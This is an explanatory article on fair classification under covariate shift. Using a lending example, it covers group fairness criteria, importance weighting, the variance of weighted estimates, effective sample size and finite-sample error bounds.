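# Fair classification under covariate shift: why importance weighting struggles when target labels are unobserved

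## What are covariate shift and group fairness?

Fair classification under covariate shift is a machine learning problem in which a developer trains a classifier, a rule that sorts people or cases into two classes, on data from one population and then uses it on a second population with a different make-up. The classifier should be accurate in the second population and treat certain groups there equally. The problem arises in lending, medicine and hiring, wherever outcomes are recorded for one place or period and the decisions concern another. Singh, Singh and colleagues observed in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) that research on changing populations has mostly dealt with accuracy, while research on fairness has mostly assumed that the population stays the same.

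Suppose a lender has operated in one region for years and has lent to everyone who applied, so it knows whether each past applicant repaid. It now opens in a new region, where people are applying for loans but nobody has yet had time to repay or default. Applicants in the old region are the source population, which supplied the labelled training data. Applicants in the new region are the target population, on which the lender will use the classifier.

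The lender knows each applicant's features x, such as income and existing debt, and a group attribute a, such as sex or ethnicity. It wants to predict the label y, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The classifier predicts ŷ from x and sometimes a, and the lender grants the loan when ŷ = 1. Together, x and a are the covariates, because the lender knows both before it decides.

### Covariate shift

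The joint distribution of covariates and labels splits into two factors:

P(x, a, y) = P(x, a) × P(y | x, a)

The bar reads "given". The first factor describes who applies. The second gives the chance that an applicant with particular covariates repays. Under covariate shift only the first factor changes. With p for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target, the assumption that Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) make in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* is:

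Source: p(x, a, y) = p(x, a) × p(y | x, a)

Target: q(x, a, y) = q(x, a) × p(y | x, a)

The same p(y | x, a) appears in both lines. In their example, which also concerns loans, fewer women apply in one area than in another, but applicants with the same covariates are equally likely to repay in both.

In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives an example of why the second factor might stay fixed. The task is to predict whether a person will have lung cancer in five years from how much they have smoked recently. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for someone whose habits stay the same. Storkey attributes this to the direction of causation, since present habits can affect disease five years later but not the reverse. Even this simple example requires setting aside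 confounding factors and passive smoking, as Storkey does.

Label shift is the opposite case, in which the frequency of the labels, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. When groups are considered, this holds within each group. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same.

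During such an outbreak, a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia, so P(y | x) changes and the covariate shift assumption no longer holds. Yet *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) also uses a medical example to illustrate covariate shift, in which two hospitals have demographically different patients but the same relationship between symptoms and disease. Both descriptions can be right, because hospitals may differ in the age of their patients or in whether there is an epidemic nearby. The field of application alone therefore doesn't determine whether covariate shift holds.

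Some papers define covariate shift more loosely. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, defines it as any change in the distribution of x, without requiring P(y | x) to stay fixed. That requirement is useful to the lender because it means applicants with the same covariates are equally likely to repay in both regions, so the old region's records carry information about the new region's applicants. If the two probabilities could differ freely, the records would carry no such information.

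The records also have to cover the right people. The support condition is that whatever occurs in the target can occur in the source:

q(x, a) > 0 implies p(x, a) > 0

Suppose that the new region has many seasonal fishermen and the old one had none. Then no repayment record describes a seasonal fisherman, and assuming that fishermen repay equally often in both regions does not help, because the old region has no repayment rate for them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) states formally that where the source distribution places zero probability, the conditional probability of the label is arbitrary, because changing it does not alter the source distribution. An average over target cases that includes such cases is therefore arbitrary too.

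The condition is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and overlap in importance sampling. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) includes it in the definition of covariate shift. The condition applies in only one direction, so the source may contain people who never appear in the target. It also applies to the pair (x, a), so data on high earners from one group can't replace data on high earners from another unless the lender assumes that the two repay alike.

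The condition also allows a type of applicant to be very rare in the source and common in the target, as long as that type can occur in the source. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, then has to use a handful of source records to represent a large part of the new region.

### Three fairness criteria

Group fairness criteria compare how a classifier treats whole groups, on average. (Individual fairness, a separate idea, requires similar treatment for similar people.) Take two groups, A and B, and let P stand for probabilities in whichever population is under examination. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

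P(ŷ = 1 | a = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = B)

For the lender, this means granting loans to the same proportion of applicants in each group. Asiaee and Aryan note in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) that the motivation comes from the disparate impact doctrine in anti-discrimination law, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity, both following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting creditworthy people in one group and uncreditworthy people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. This can happen without ill will when training data on one group are scarce. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor,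 one with ŷ = y for everyone.

Their alternatives bring in the label. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the proportion of people with y = 1 whom the classifier accepts:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = B)

People who would repay then have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds adds a requirement about people who would default. Their chance of getting a loan, the false positive rate, must be equal across groups too:

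P(ŷ = 1 | y = k, a = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = k, a = B), for k = 0 and k = 1

A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria. But checking either one directly requires knowing y, whereas checking demographic parity requires only predictions and group membership.

Classifiers rarely achieve exact equality, so researchers usually ask that the fairness gap stay below some tolerance. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between two groups in the rate that a criterion requires to be equal. Equalized odds has two gaps, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) measures unfairness by adding up such gaps.

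### A worked example

Suppose the lender uses a single feature x, equal to 1 for applicants with a steady income and 0 for everyone else. In both groups and both regions, applicants with x = 1 repay with probability 0.8 and applicants with x = 0 repay with probability 0.2. The classifier accepts exactly those with x = 1.

In the source, 500 of every 1,000 applicants from each group have x = 1, and 400 of them repay. The other 500 have x = 0, and 100 of them repay. The classifier accepts 400 of the 500 repayers, a true positive rate of 0.80, and 100 of the 500 defaulters, a false positive rate of 0.20. The numbers are the same for A and B, so the classifier satisfies all three criteria.

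In the target, group A is unchanged, but only 30% of group B has x = 1. Out of 1,000 group B applicants, 240 of the 300 with x = 1 repay, as do 140 of the 700 with x = 0. The classifier therefore accepts 240 of the 380 repayers and 60 of the 620 defaulters.

| Population and group | Share with x = 1 (all accepted) | Share who repay | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
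| Source, groups A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Target, group A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Target, group B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.24/0.38 = 0.63 | 0.06/0.62 = 0.10 |

The classifier now fails every criterion. The gap between groups is 0.20 in acceptance rates, about 0.17 in true positive rates and about 0.10 in false positive rates. Neither the classifier nor the probability of repayment at a given x has changed. Fairness in the source therefore does not imply fairness in the target, even when covariate shift holds exactly and the support condition is met.

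The true positive rate falls because the classifier refuses everyone with x = 0, and such people now make up 37% of group B's repayers, up from 20%. If a share s of a group has x = 1, its true positive rate is 0.8s / (0.2 + 0.6s) and its false positive rate is 0.2s / (0.8 − 0.6s). Both rates increase with s. The gaps open because the shift affects the groups differently. If both groups had moved to 30%, both would have had worse prospects, but the gaps would have stayed at zero. Changing only the relative size of the groups would also have opened no gap, because each criterion uses rates calculated within groups.

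*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this dependence infra-marginality. At a fixed risk threshold, a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed in the group, so a difference in error rates may mean that the groups face different thresholds, or only that their risks differ. This is a reason for caution before calling the lender in the example discriminatory, since it treats any two applicants with the same x alike. But if the lender has committed to equal opportunity, it still falls short, because creditworthy people in group B get loans less often than creditworthy people in group A. The lender would not notice this from its own loan book, because 80% of accepted applicants repay in both groups and both regions.

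Under label shift, by contrast, group B's repayment rate could fall from 0.50 to the same 0.38 while P(x | y) stays fixed. Then 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters still have x = 1, so both error rates stay the same. Only the acceptance rate changes, to 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.43, which breaks demographic parity. Chen and colleagues, and Asiaee and Aryan, show more generally that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds still does so under label shift within groups, but can lose demographic parity. The same drop in repayment can therefore preserve or break equal opportunity, depending on which conditional probability stayed fixed.

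Fairness can also fail to transfer between populations in real data. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, trained models on the American Community Survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They adjusted each model's acceptance thresholds to satisfy demographic parity by race in one US state, then applied it to the others. The gap in acceptance rates between racial groups varied substantially from state to state, and a model that satisfied parity in its home state could violate it elsewhere. A fixed classifier's acceptance rates depend only on the covariates, so apart from sampling error, the change must arise because the covariates were distributed differently within the racial groups. The states may well differ in P(y | x, a) too, but that would not affect the acceptance rates.

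Shifts over time looked milder. Ding and colleagues found that a model trained on national data from 2014 lost some accuracy by 2018, but its demographic parity gap hardly changed. National averaging may partly explain this stability, since Chen and colleagues studied individual states over the same years and give an example in which the violation grows.

### The data at hand

The lender's source data consist of labelled examples (x, a, y), which record covariates, group and repayment. Its target data contain only (x, a), because the people there have applied but have not yet had a chance to repay. Both Rezaei and colleagues and Asiaee and Aryan start from this setting. Asiaee and Aryan describe it as common, since historical labels exist while new ones are expensive or slow to arrive.

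With these data the lender can measure demographic parity in the new region directly, by running the classifier on the applicants and counting acceptances in each group. In the example, the acceptance rates are 0.50 and 0.30. The lender cannot count true and false positives in the same way, because it does not know which of the new applicants would repay. It has to estimate those rates from the source labels, which requires an assumption about how the two regions are related. Singh and colleagues state as a formal proposition that finding the best fair classifier for the target is impossible in general without such an assumption. Covariate shift together with the support condition is one, and it allows the lender to use p(y | x, a) from the old region in the new region. The lender cannot confirm from the unlabelled applications that the assumption is true.

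## How does importance weighting correct for covariate shift, and when is it needed?

Importance weighting lets the lender estimate an average over its new applicants from the records of its old ones. Each old record counts for more or less, depending on how common such applicants are in the new region. The importance weight is the ratio of the two densities or, for categories, of the two shares:

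w(x, a) = q(x, a) / p(x, a)

In the worked example, half of group B had a steady income in the old region and 30% had one in the new region. If group B makes up the same share of applicants in both regions, a group B record with a steady income (x = 1) gets weight 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and one without (x = 0) gets weight 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

Suppose the lender wants to know how often its classifier refuses someone in group B who would have repaid. In the old region this happened to 100 applicants in every 1,000, all with x = 0. After weighting, those 100 records count as 140, which gives the correct rate for the new region, 0.14, without using any labels from there.

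### The weighting identity

The same calculation works for any loss ℓ(x, a, y), a number that measures how bad a prediction is, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Take the source average of w times the loss, written as a sum (for continuous covariates, an integral):

Σ p(x, a) × p(y | x, a) × [q(x, a) / p(x, a)] × ℓ(x, a, y)

The two copies of p(x, a) cancel:

Σ q(x, a) × p(y | x, a) × ℓ(x, a, y)

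Under covariate shift, p(y | x, a) equals q(y | x, a), so this becomes:

Σ q(x, a) × q(y | x, a) × ℓ(x, a, y)

The last sum is the target average of the loss. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the same derivation in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Without the covariate shift assumption, the right weight would be the ratio of the joint densities, q(x, a, y) / p(x, a, y), and the lender would need target labels to find it. Under the assumption, P(y | x, a) cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving a ratio that involves only covariates. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state the identity more generally, for any function of the covariates and label that has a finite average.

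The first cancellation requires p(x, a) to be positive wherever q(x, a) is, which is the support condition. If 10% of the new applicants are seasonal fishermen and the old region had none, the weighted average covers only the other 90%, and the weights average 0.9 instead of 1. No choice of weights can fix this, because the old data contains no fishermen to weight.

When the condition holds, the weighted average over n source records is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. Estimates from many source samples would centre on the true value, though any single one may be far from it. Unbiasedness also requires that the lender know the weights exactly and fix the classifier before seeing the records. If the lender picks the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on those same records, that loss will tend to underestimate the target loss, just as training loss does in ordinary training.

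### Weighted training

Training usually means choosing, from some family of models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training records. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed minimising the weighted average instead, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The proposal concerned maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters β that make the observed labels most probable. If f(y | x, a; β) is the probability that the model assigns to label y, the weighted version picks the β that minimises:

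(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ, aᵢ) × [−log f(yᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ; β)]

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary maximum likelihood. The bracketed term can be replaced with another loss, and machine learning researchers call the general procedure importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation.

A small regression without the group attribute shows what the weights change. The lender uses least squares to fit a straight line that predicts its profit on a loan from the applicant's income band, coded 0, 1 or 2. Average profit is zero in the low band, where defaults cancel out the interest, $300 in the middle band, and zero in the high band, where borrowers repay early. These averages are the same in both regions, but high earners are rarer in the old region.

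| Income band | Average profit | Source share | Target share | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | $0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | $100 | $300 |
| Middle (1) | $300 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| High (2) | $0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | $300 | $100 |

With many records, the unweighted fit approaches the line 100 + 100x, and the weighted fit approaches 300 − 100x, which slopes the opposite way. No straight line passes through all three averages, so the best fit depends on where most of the applicants are. The unweighted line makes its largest error on high earners, who are common in the new region. Its mean squared error against the true averages there is 34,000, compared with 18,000 for the weighted line. Predicting the new region's overall average of $180 for everyone would give 21,600, so the unweighted line is worse than ignoring income.

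A family of models is correctly specified if it contains the true relationship and misspecified if it does not, as with straight lines here. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarises Shimodaira's result. Under misspecification, ordinary maximum likelihood approaches the model that fits best in the source, which can be very different from the one that fits best in the target. Weighted maximum likelihood approaches the model that fits best in the target.

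### Correct models

If the lender fitted a curve a + bx + cx² instead of a line, the curve could pass through all three averages, so the weighted and unweighted fits would both approach the truth. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument for why this happens with maximum likelihood. Let β* be the true parameters. At any covariate value, the expected loss of another β exceeds that of β* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's probabilities under β, which is never negative. Since β* is best at every covariate value, it is also best on average in any population.

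The weights then have no bias to remove, and they usually make the fit noisier. Suppose profits did follow a straight line, with the same noise variance σ² in every band. With the shares in the table, estimating the line from n source records adds about 2.44σ²/n to the squared error in the new region without weights, and about 3.33σ²/n with them. The weighted fit needs about 36% more records to be as accurate, because it relies heavily on the few high earners.

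Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a general result of this kind. For a correctly specified model with finitely many parameters, the excess target loss of unweighted maximum likelihood is, up to a logarithmic factor, at most of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. I_S describes how precisely the source data determine the parameters, and I_T describes how much errors in the parameters matter in the target. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is 2.44 in the straight-line example and would be 2, the number of parameters, without shift.

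Shimodaira had already shown that, in very large samples, no other weighting of the likelihood is more efficient than equal weights when the model is correct. Ge and colleagues extended the comparison to all algorithms and to finite samples, proving a lower bound of the same order. Their result doesn't limit how large the weights may be, but it requires a smooth loss with a single minimum and enough data. For logistic regression, the required sample size grows with the fourth power of the number of covariates, though they say this may be more than necessary. In their logistic regression example, the target is the source moved by a distance r, and the rate is (d + r²)/n for d covariates, so the shift raises the rate only slightly when r² is well below d.

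Ge and colleagues proved that when the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can fail to approach the right answer even where the weighted version does. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bound on the weights, and they showed it to be optimal only in a specially constructed case.

All of this concerns estimating P(y | x, a), but a lender that no longer needs weights to predict repayment still has to work out how its decisions affect the groups in the new region.

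### Flexible models

A natural response to misspecification is to use a more flexible model. Kernel ridge regression is a standard example in theoretical work. It chooses the function that minimises the squared error plus λ times a penalty on the function's complexity. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied it without weights, assuming that the true regression function (the average of y at each x) belongs to the kernel's family and that no weight exceeds a bound B. For noise level σ and a family whose smoothness is described by α, the squared error in the target is at most of order

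(σ²B log n / n)^(2α/(2α + 1))

Up to a logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee a better rate over all shifts with the same bound. The lender needs to know B to set the penalty λ, since the best λ shrinks as B grows, but it does not need the individual weights.

The form of the regularisation matters, however. Without covariate shift, a lender could do equally well by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on complexity, set at the complexity of the true function. Ma and colleagues constructed shifts where, if B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), the error of the limited fit stays above a positive constant while that of the penalised fit falls as n^(−2/9). They also studied shifts in which the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, the source average of w². There they proved a guarantee for a weighted fit with the largest weights capped, so weighting can have a role even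 when the model is correct. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis from squared error to a broad family of losses, including several used for classification.

Gogolashvili and colleagues examined kernel models that are flexible but still misspecified. An additive model, for example, can fit flexible curves in income and in debt but cannot represent an interaction between them. In such a family, the function closest to the truth on average over the source usually differs from the one closest on average over the target. They proved a bound on the target error with two parts. The first shrinks as the sample size n grows, and the second is the distance between the function that the fit approaches under the chosen weights and the best function for the target. The second part is zero with the true weights,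 but in an unweighted fit it remains however much data the lender collects.

With the true weights, if they are bounded, the remaining error falls at least as fast as n^(−r/(2r + s)), which matches the best rate without covariate shift. Here r (between 1/2 and 1) describes the smoothness of the best function, and s (between 0 and 1) describes the richness of the family. If the weights are unbounded, the guaranteed rate can slow to n^(−r/(2r + 1)). The analysis also applies to classifiers that predict a label of −1 or 1 from the sign of the fitted function, because their excess error rate is at most the distance between the fitted and true functions.

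Gogolashvili and colleagues also ran simulations in which the source inputs centred on 0 and the target inputs on 1.5. With a smooth true function and a flexible Gaussian kernel, the unweighted fit did slightly better than the weighted one when each used its best penalty. Weighting helped when the true function was nearly a step. This second result lies outside their theorem, because a Gaussian kernel can approximate a step as closely as desired given enough data. The weights improved the fit on a limited sample but would not change the function it converges to as the sample grows. In their other simulation, which is closer to the theory, they used polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 7 and found a clear benefit from weighting at degree 1, which is ordinary linear regression.

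*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (Gogolashvili, 2023) shows that under covariate shift, the bias from using the wrong weights disappears if the model family is flexible enough to contain the true function. Under label shift the bias remains, because P(y | x) has changed and a more flexible model only learns the source P(y | x) more accurately.

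Whether weights are needed in practice therefore depends largely on how close the model is to being correct. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately correct, but Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that even very flexible model families leave some functions out. The lender can check its model against the source labels, but this check is least informative where source records are scarce relative to target applicants, which is where the weights are large. To avoid choosing between weighted and unweighted fits, Zhang and colleagues average several fits, ranging from unweighted to fully weighted. They prove that if the model is misspecified, their average does as well in large samples as the best possible average of those fits. If the model is correct, a suitable penalty makes the average concentrate near the unweighted fit.

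### Neural networks that fit every training point

Importance weights may have little effect on large neural networks, whether or not the lender needs the correction. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first documented this. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the more heavily weighted class. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the share of images they classified as dogs no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

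The final networks also made similar predictions on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, a majority vote among nine networks with different random starting points decided the label of each test image. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Networks with the same importance weights but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. Voting makes the 82% figure steadier, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the weights evidently made little difference. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect took more than 100 epochs to settle in that case, whereas practitioners usually train BERT on such tasks for three or four.

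The explanation comes from theory about linear classifiers. Suppose that some classifier gets every training point right. Multiplying all its parameters by a constant above 1 makes it more confident and lowers its loss further, so training never reaches a minimum and the parameters keep growing. For a point at distance m from the boundary, the loss is roughly exp(−cm), where c is the size of the parameters. Giving the point weight w changes this to:

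w × exp(−cm) = exp(−c × [m − (log w)/c])

The weight therefore acts like moving the point (log w)/c closer to the boundary. As c grows, this shift goes to zero, and the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, whose position depends only on where the points lie. In the regression example, by contrast, the line could not fit every point, so the weights determined which errors it made.

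Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed this explanation formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), they found that for common losses, weights leave the learned model unchanged but can speed up training on imbalanced data. The theory is still incomplete for realistic networks. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that the theory identifies the final classifier only in limited settings, and that even for two-layer linear networks, nobody has rigorously shown that training reaches the widest possible margin.

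The weights can lose their effect even when the network has not learned the true P(y | x, a). Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class, and the weights still had little influence, since the network could fit the wrong labels too. A lender's data are noisy in a similar way, because some applicants with good prospects default. If the lender records only whether income is steady, many applicants with identical covariates will have different outcomes, so no classifier can fit every record and the weights keep their effect. But with hundreds of features per applicant, every record may be unique, and a large network can memorise them all.

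In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated much of the work with seven weight ratios between 128:1 and 1:128, three random starting points and 500 epochs. By about epoch 230, networks with all seven ratios classified half of the cat and dog test images as dogs, the correct share. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, Vo found that logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs, but a small neural network did not.

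The experiments in both studies weighted examples by class, which corresponds to label shift. The argument about margins applies equally to weights based on covariates, but there is little direct evidence for this. Vo tested it by merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle", then changing the mix within each class between training and testing. The weighted network, the unweighted network and one trained without any shift all scored about 0.503, which is no better than guessing. Vo attributes the result to the variety within each merged class and reports negligible gains from weighting. But the network trained without shift also failed, so the test provides little evidence about weighting.

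Several changes to training can restore some of the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, did so. The margin argument would predict this, since the penalty stops c from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Vo found the same, except that L2 regularisation made no difference when the training classes were imbalanced. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples from one class, instead of giving them less weight, clearly changed the predictions. *Thumb on the Scale* cites work by Kini and colleagues in which an altered loss overcomes the problem.

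Stopping training early also preserves the effect. The identity gives each record a specific weight, but with early stopping or an L2 penalty, that weight's influence also depends on the number of epochs or the strength of the penalty. The lender has to choose that setting, and Byrd and Lipton left open whether there is a principled way to do so.

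## Why are importance-weighted estimates so variable in finite samples?

Suppose seasonal fishermen make up 1 in 1,000 applicants in the lender's old region and 1 in 10 in the new one. The support condition holds, so weighting is unbiased. A fisherman's record gets weight 0.1/0.001 = 100, and everyone else's gets about 0.9. Assume the lender knows these weights exactly, so there is no error from estimating them.

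A sample of 1,000 old records contains one fisherman on average, just enough to give fishermen their correct 10% share. But with probability 0.37 it contains none, and the weighted average then leaves out a tenth of the new region. With probability 0.18 it contains two, who count for 20%, and with probability 0.08 it contains three or more. These errors cancel out over many samples, but the lender has only one sample. Even if it contains exactly one fisherman, whether that person repaid determines the estimate for all the fishermen in the new region.

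### The second moment of the weights

The weights always average 1 in the source, because Σ p × (q/p) = Σ q = 1. Writing E for the source average, their variance is therefore:

Var(w) = E[w²] − 1

E[w²] is the second moment of the weights. It equals 1 when there is no shift and grows with the shift. It can also be written as an average over the target:

E[w²] = Σ p(x, a) × w(x, a)² = Σ q(x, a) × w(x, a)

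The second moment is thus the average weight of a target case. In the fishermen example it is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 10.8. For group B in the worked example, where the weights were 0.6 and 1.4, it is only 1.16.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, connect this quantity to the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of order α is:

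D_α = log E[w^α] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence D_α becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of the importance weights' second moment, so the second moment is exp(D₂).

The variance of a weighted average also depends on the loss ℓ. If R is the true average loss in the target, the weighted average over n source records has variance:

(E[w²ℓ²] − R²) / n

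For a loss between 0 and 1, E[w²ℓ²] is at most E[w²]. The two are equal for a classifier that is wrong about everyone, whose weighted error is the average of the sampled weights. With 1,000 records in the fishermen example, that average has a standard deviation of 0.10, although the true error is 1. A classifier with few errors is easier to assess because, if no weight exceeds B, E[w²ℓ²] is at most B × R, which is small when R is small enough.

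### Effective sample size

Statisticians usually express the cost of weighting as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / E[w²]

The effective sample size is meant to be the number of labelled target cases that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. It is 93 for the 1,000 records in the fishermen example and 862 for 1,000 group B records in the worked example.

To motivate the formula, suppose we average independent outcomes, each with variance σ², using fixed weights w. The average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², the same as an unweighted average of (Σw)² / Σw² outcomes. In a large source sample, this equivalent number of outcomes approaches n / E[w²]. The argument does not apply exactly to importance weighting, because the weights and the outcomes both depend on the covariates.

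Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the effective sample size formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong and reconstructed its derivation. The derivation starts with a ratio between the variances of two estimates, one from target cases and one from weighted cases. This ratio depends on what is being estimated, but the derivation uses approximations that remove that dependence. Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994 that nothing guarantees that the neglected term is small. Elvira and his co-authors conclude that the formula is hard to defend even as an approximation.

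In the worked example, 14% of applicants in group B's target population would repay but the classifier refuses them, and 6% will default but it accepts them. Using 1,000 source records to estimate the first figure is about as precise as using 680 target cases. For the second figure, the equivalent is about 1,740 target cases, because the accepted applicants all have a steady income and such people are more common in the source. The effective sample size formula gives 862 for both, and it can never give more than n. The effective sample size therefore usefully summarizes how uneven the weights are, but it is only a heuristic for the precision of a particular estimate.

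### Normal distributions

The cost of a shift is easy to calculate when a covariate has a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let the source be N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target N(d, 1), so that d is the shift in standard deviations. Dividing the densities gives:

w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

For a standard normal x, the average of exp(tx) is exp(t²/2). With t = 2d, this gives:

E[w²] = exp(−d²) × E[exp(2dx)] = exp(−d²) × exp(2d²) = exp(d²)

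| Shift d | Second moment | Effective size of 1,000 records | Expected source records above the target mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 779 | 309 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 368 | 159 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18 | 23 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.12 | 1.3 |

Half of the target lies above its mean, so the last column shows how many source records represent that half. At d = 3 there is often only one or none. An effective size below one means that, by this measure, the weighted estimate is less precise than an estimate from a single labelled target case.

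Even these figures can be too high. For estimating the target mean of x itself with weights rescaled to sum to 1, a direct calculation for large samples gives an effective sample size of n / [(1 + d²) exp(d²)], or 184 instead of 368 at d = 1. In simulations with shifts of up to three standard deviations, Elvira and colleagues found that the usual formula overstated the true effective size at every sample size they tried, and by more as the shift grew.

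Differences in spread can do more damage than differences in mean. If the source has standard deviation s and the target t, the second moment is finite only if:

s² > t²/2

If the source and target are both normal, the weights have a finite second moment only when the source standard deviation, s, is more than about 0.71 times the target's, t. Otherwise the squared weights grow too fast in the tails for the shrinking source density to offset them. With equal means and r = s/t, the second moment is r² / √(2r² − 1). It is only 1.51 when the source is twice as wide as the target, but infinite when the source is half as wide. In the second case, the weighted average is still unbiased and still converges to the truth, but its variance may be infinite and its error may shrink much more slowly than 1/√n.

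### Many covariates

Real applicants have many features, and small shifts in each one compound. When the covariates are independent, the weight is a product with one factor per covariate, so the second moments multiply too. A shift of 0.5 in a single covariate reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 records to 779. The same shift in each of 20 independent covariates gives a second moment of exp(20 × 0.5²) = 148 and reduces the effective sample size to about 7. Someone comparing the two regions one feature at a time would see no alarming shift.

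Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved that adding a covariate never lowers the Rényi divergence of order 2, so it never raises the effective sample size in a large sample. Dependence between covariates affects only how much the effective sample size falls. The result holds even if the added covariate has no bearing on the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that a shift in such a covariate can make the weighted loss more variable even when the weights are known.

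Maia Polo and Vicente illustrated the effect with simulated data in which the outcome depended only on the first covariate. They shifted every covariate by the same amount and trained decision trees with the true weights on samples of a million records. As they added irrelevant covariates, the effective sample size fell and the trees' prediction error in the target grew. Decision trees are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant features, so the weights are the more likely cause of the increased error.

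They also ran experiments on ten real datasets, adding random noise features where necessary to give each at least 32 features. They split each dataset into source and target so unevenly that the effective sample size was below 1% of the source sample. Trees trained on a few selected features with estimated weights systematically did better than trees trained on all the features, often by a large margin even when the latter used the true weights. Maia Polo and Vicente take this as evidence that small effective samples do more harm than errors in the weights. The test was severe, however, because they kept only the 75 splits per dataset in which training on source data did worst compared with training on target data. Selecting features also changes both the weights and the prediction problem, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

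### Guarantees for finite samples

How far can the weighted error on n records be from the true target error? Cortes, Mansour and Mohri answered this for known weights and a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose first that no weight exceeds B. For a classifier chosen in advance, a standard inequality for bounded variables (Hoeffding's) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|true error − weighted error| ≤ B × √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

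This is often useless, because B can be very large. For the fishermen example with δ = 0.05, the margin on the right is 4.3, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A sharper inequality (Bernstein's) takes the variance into account as well:

true error ≤ weighted error + 2B log(1/δ) / 3n + √(2 E[w²] log(1/δ) / n)

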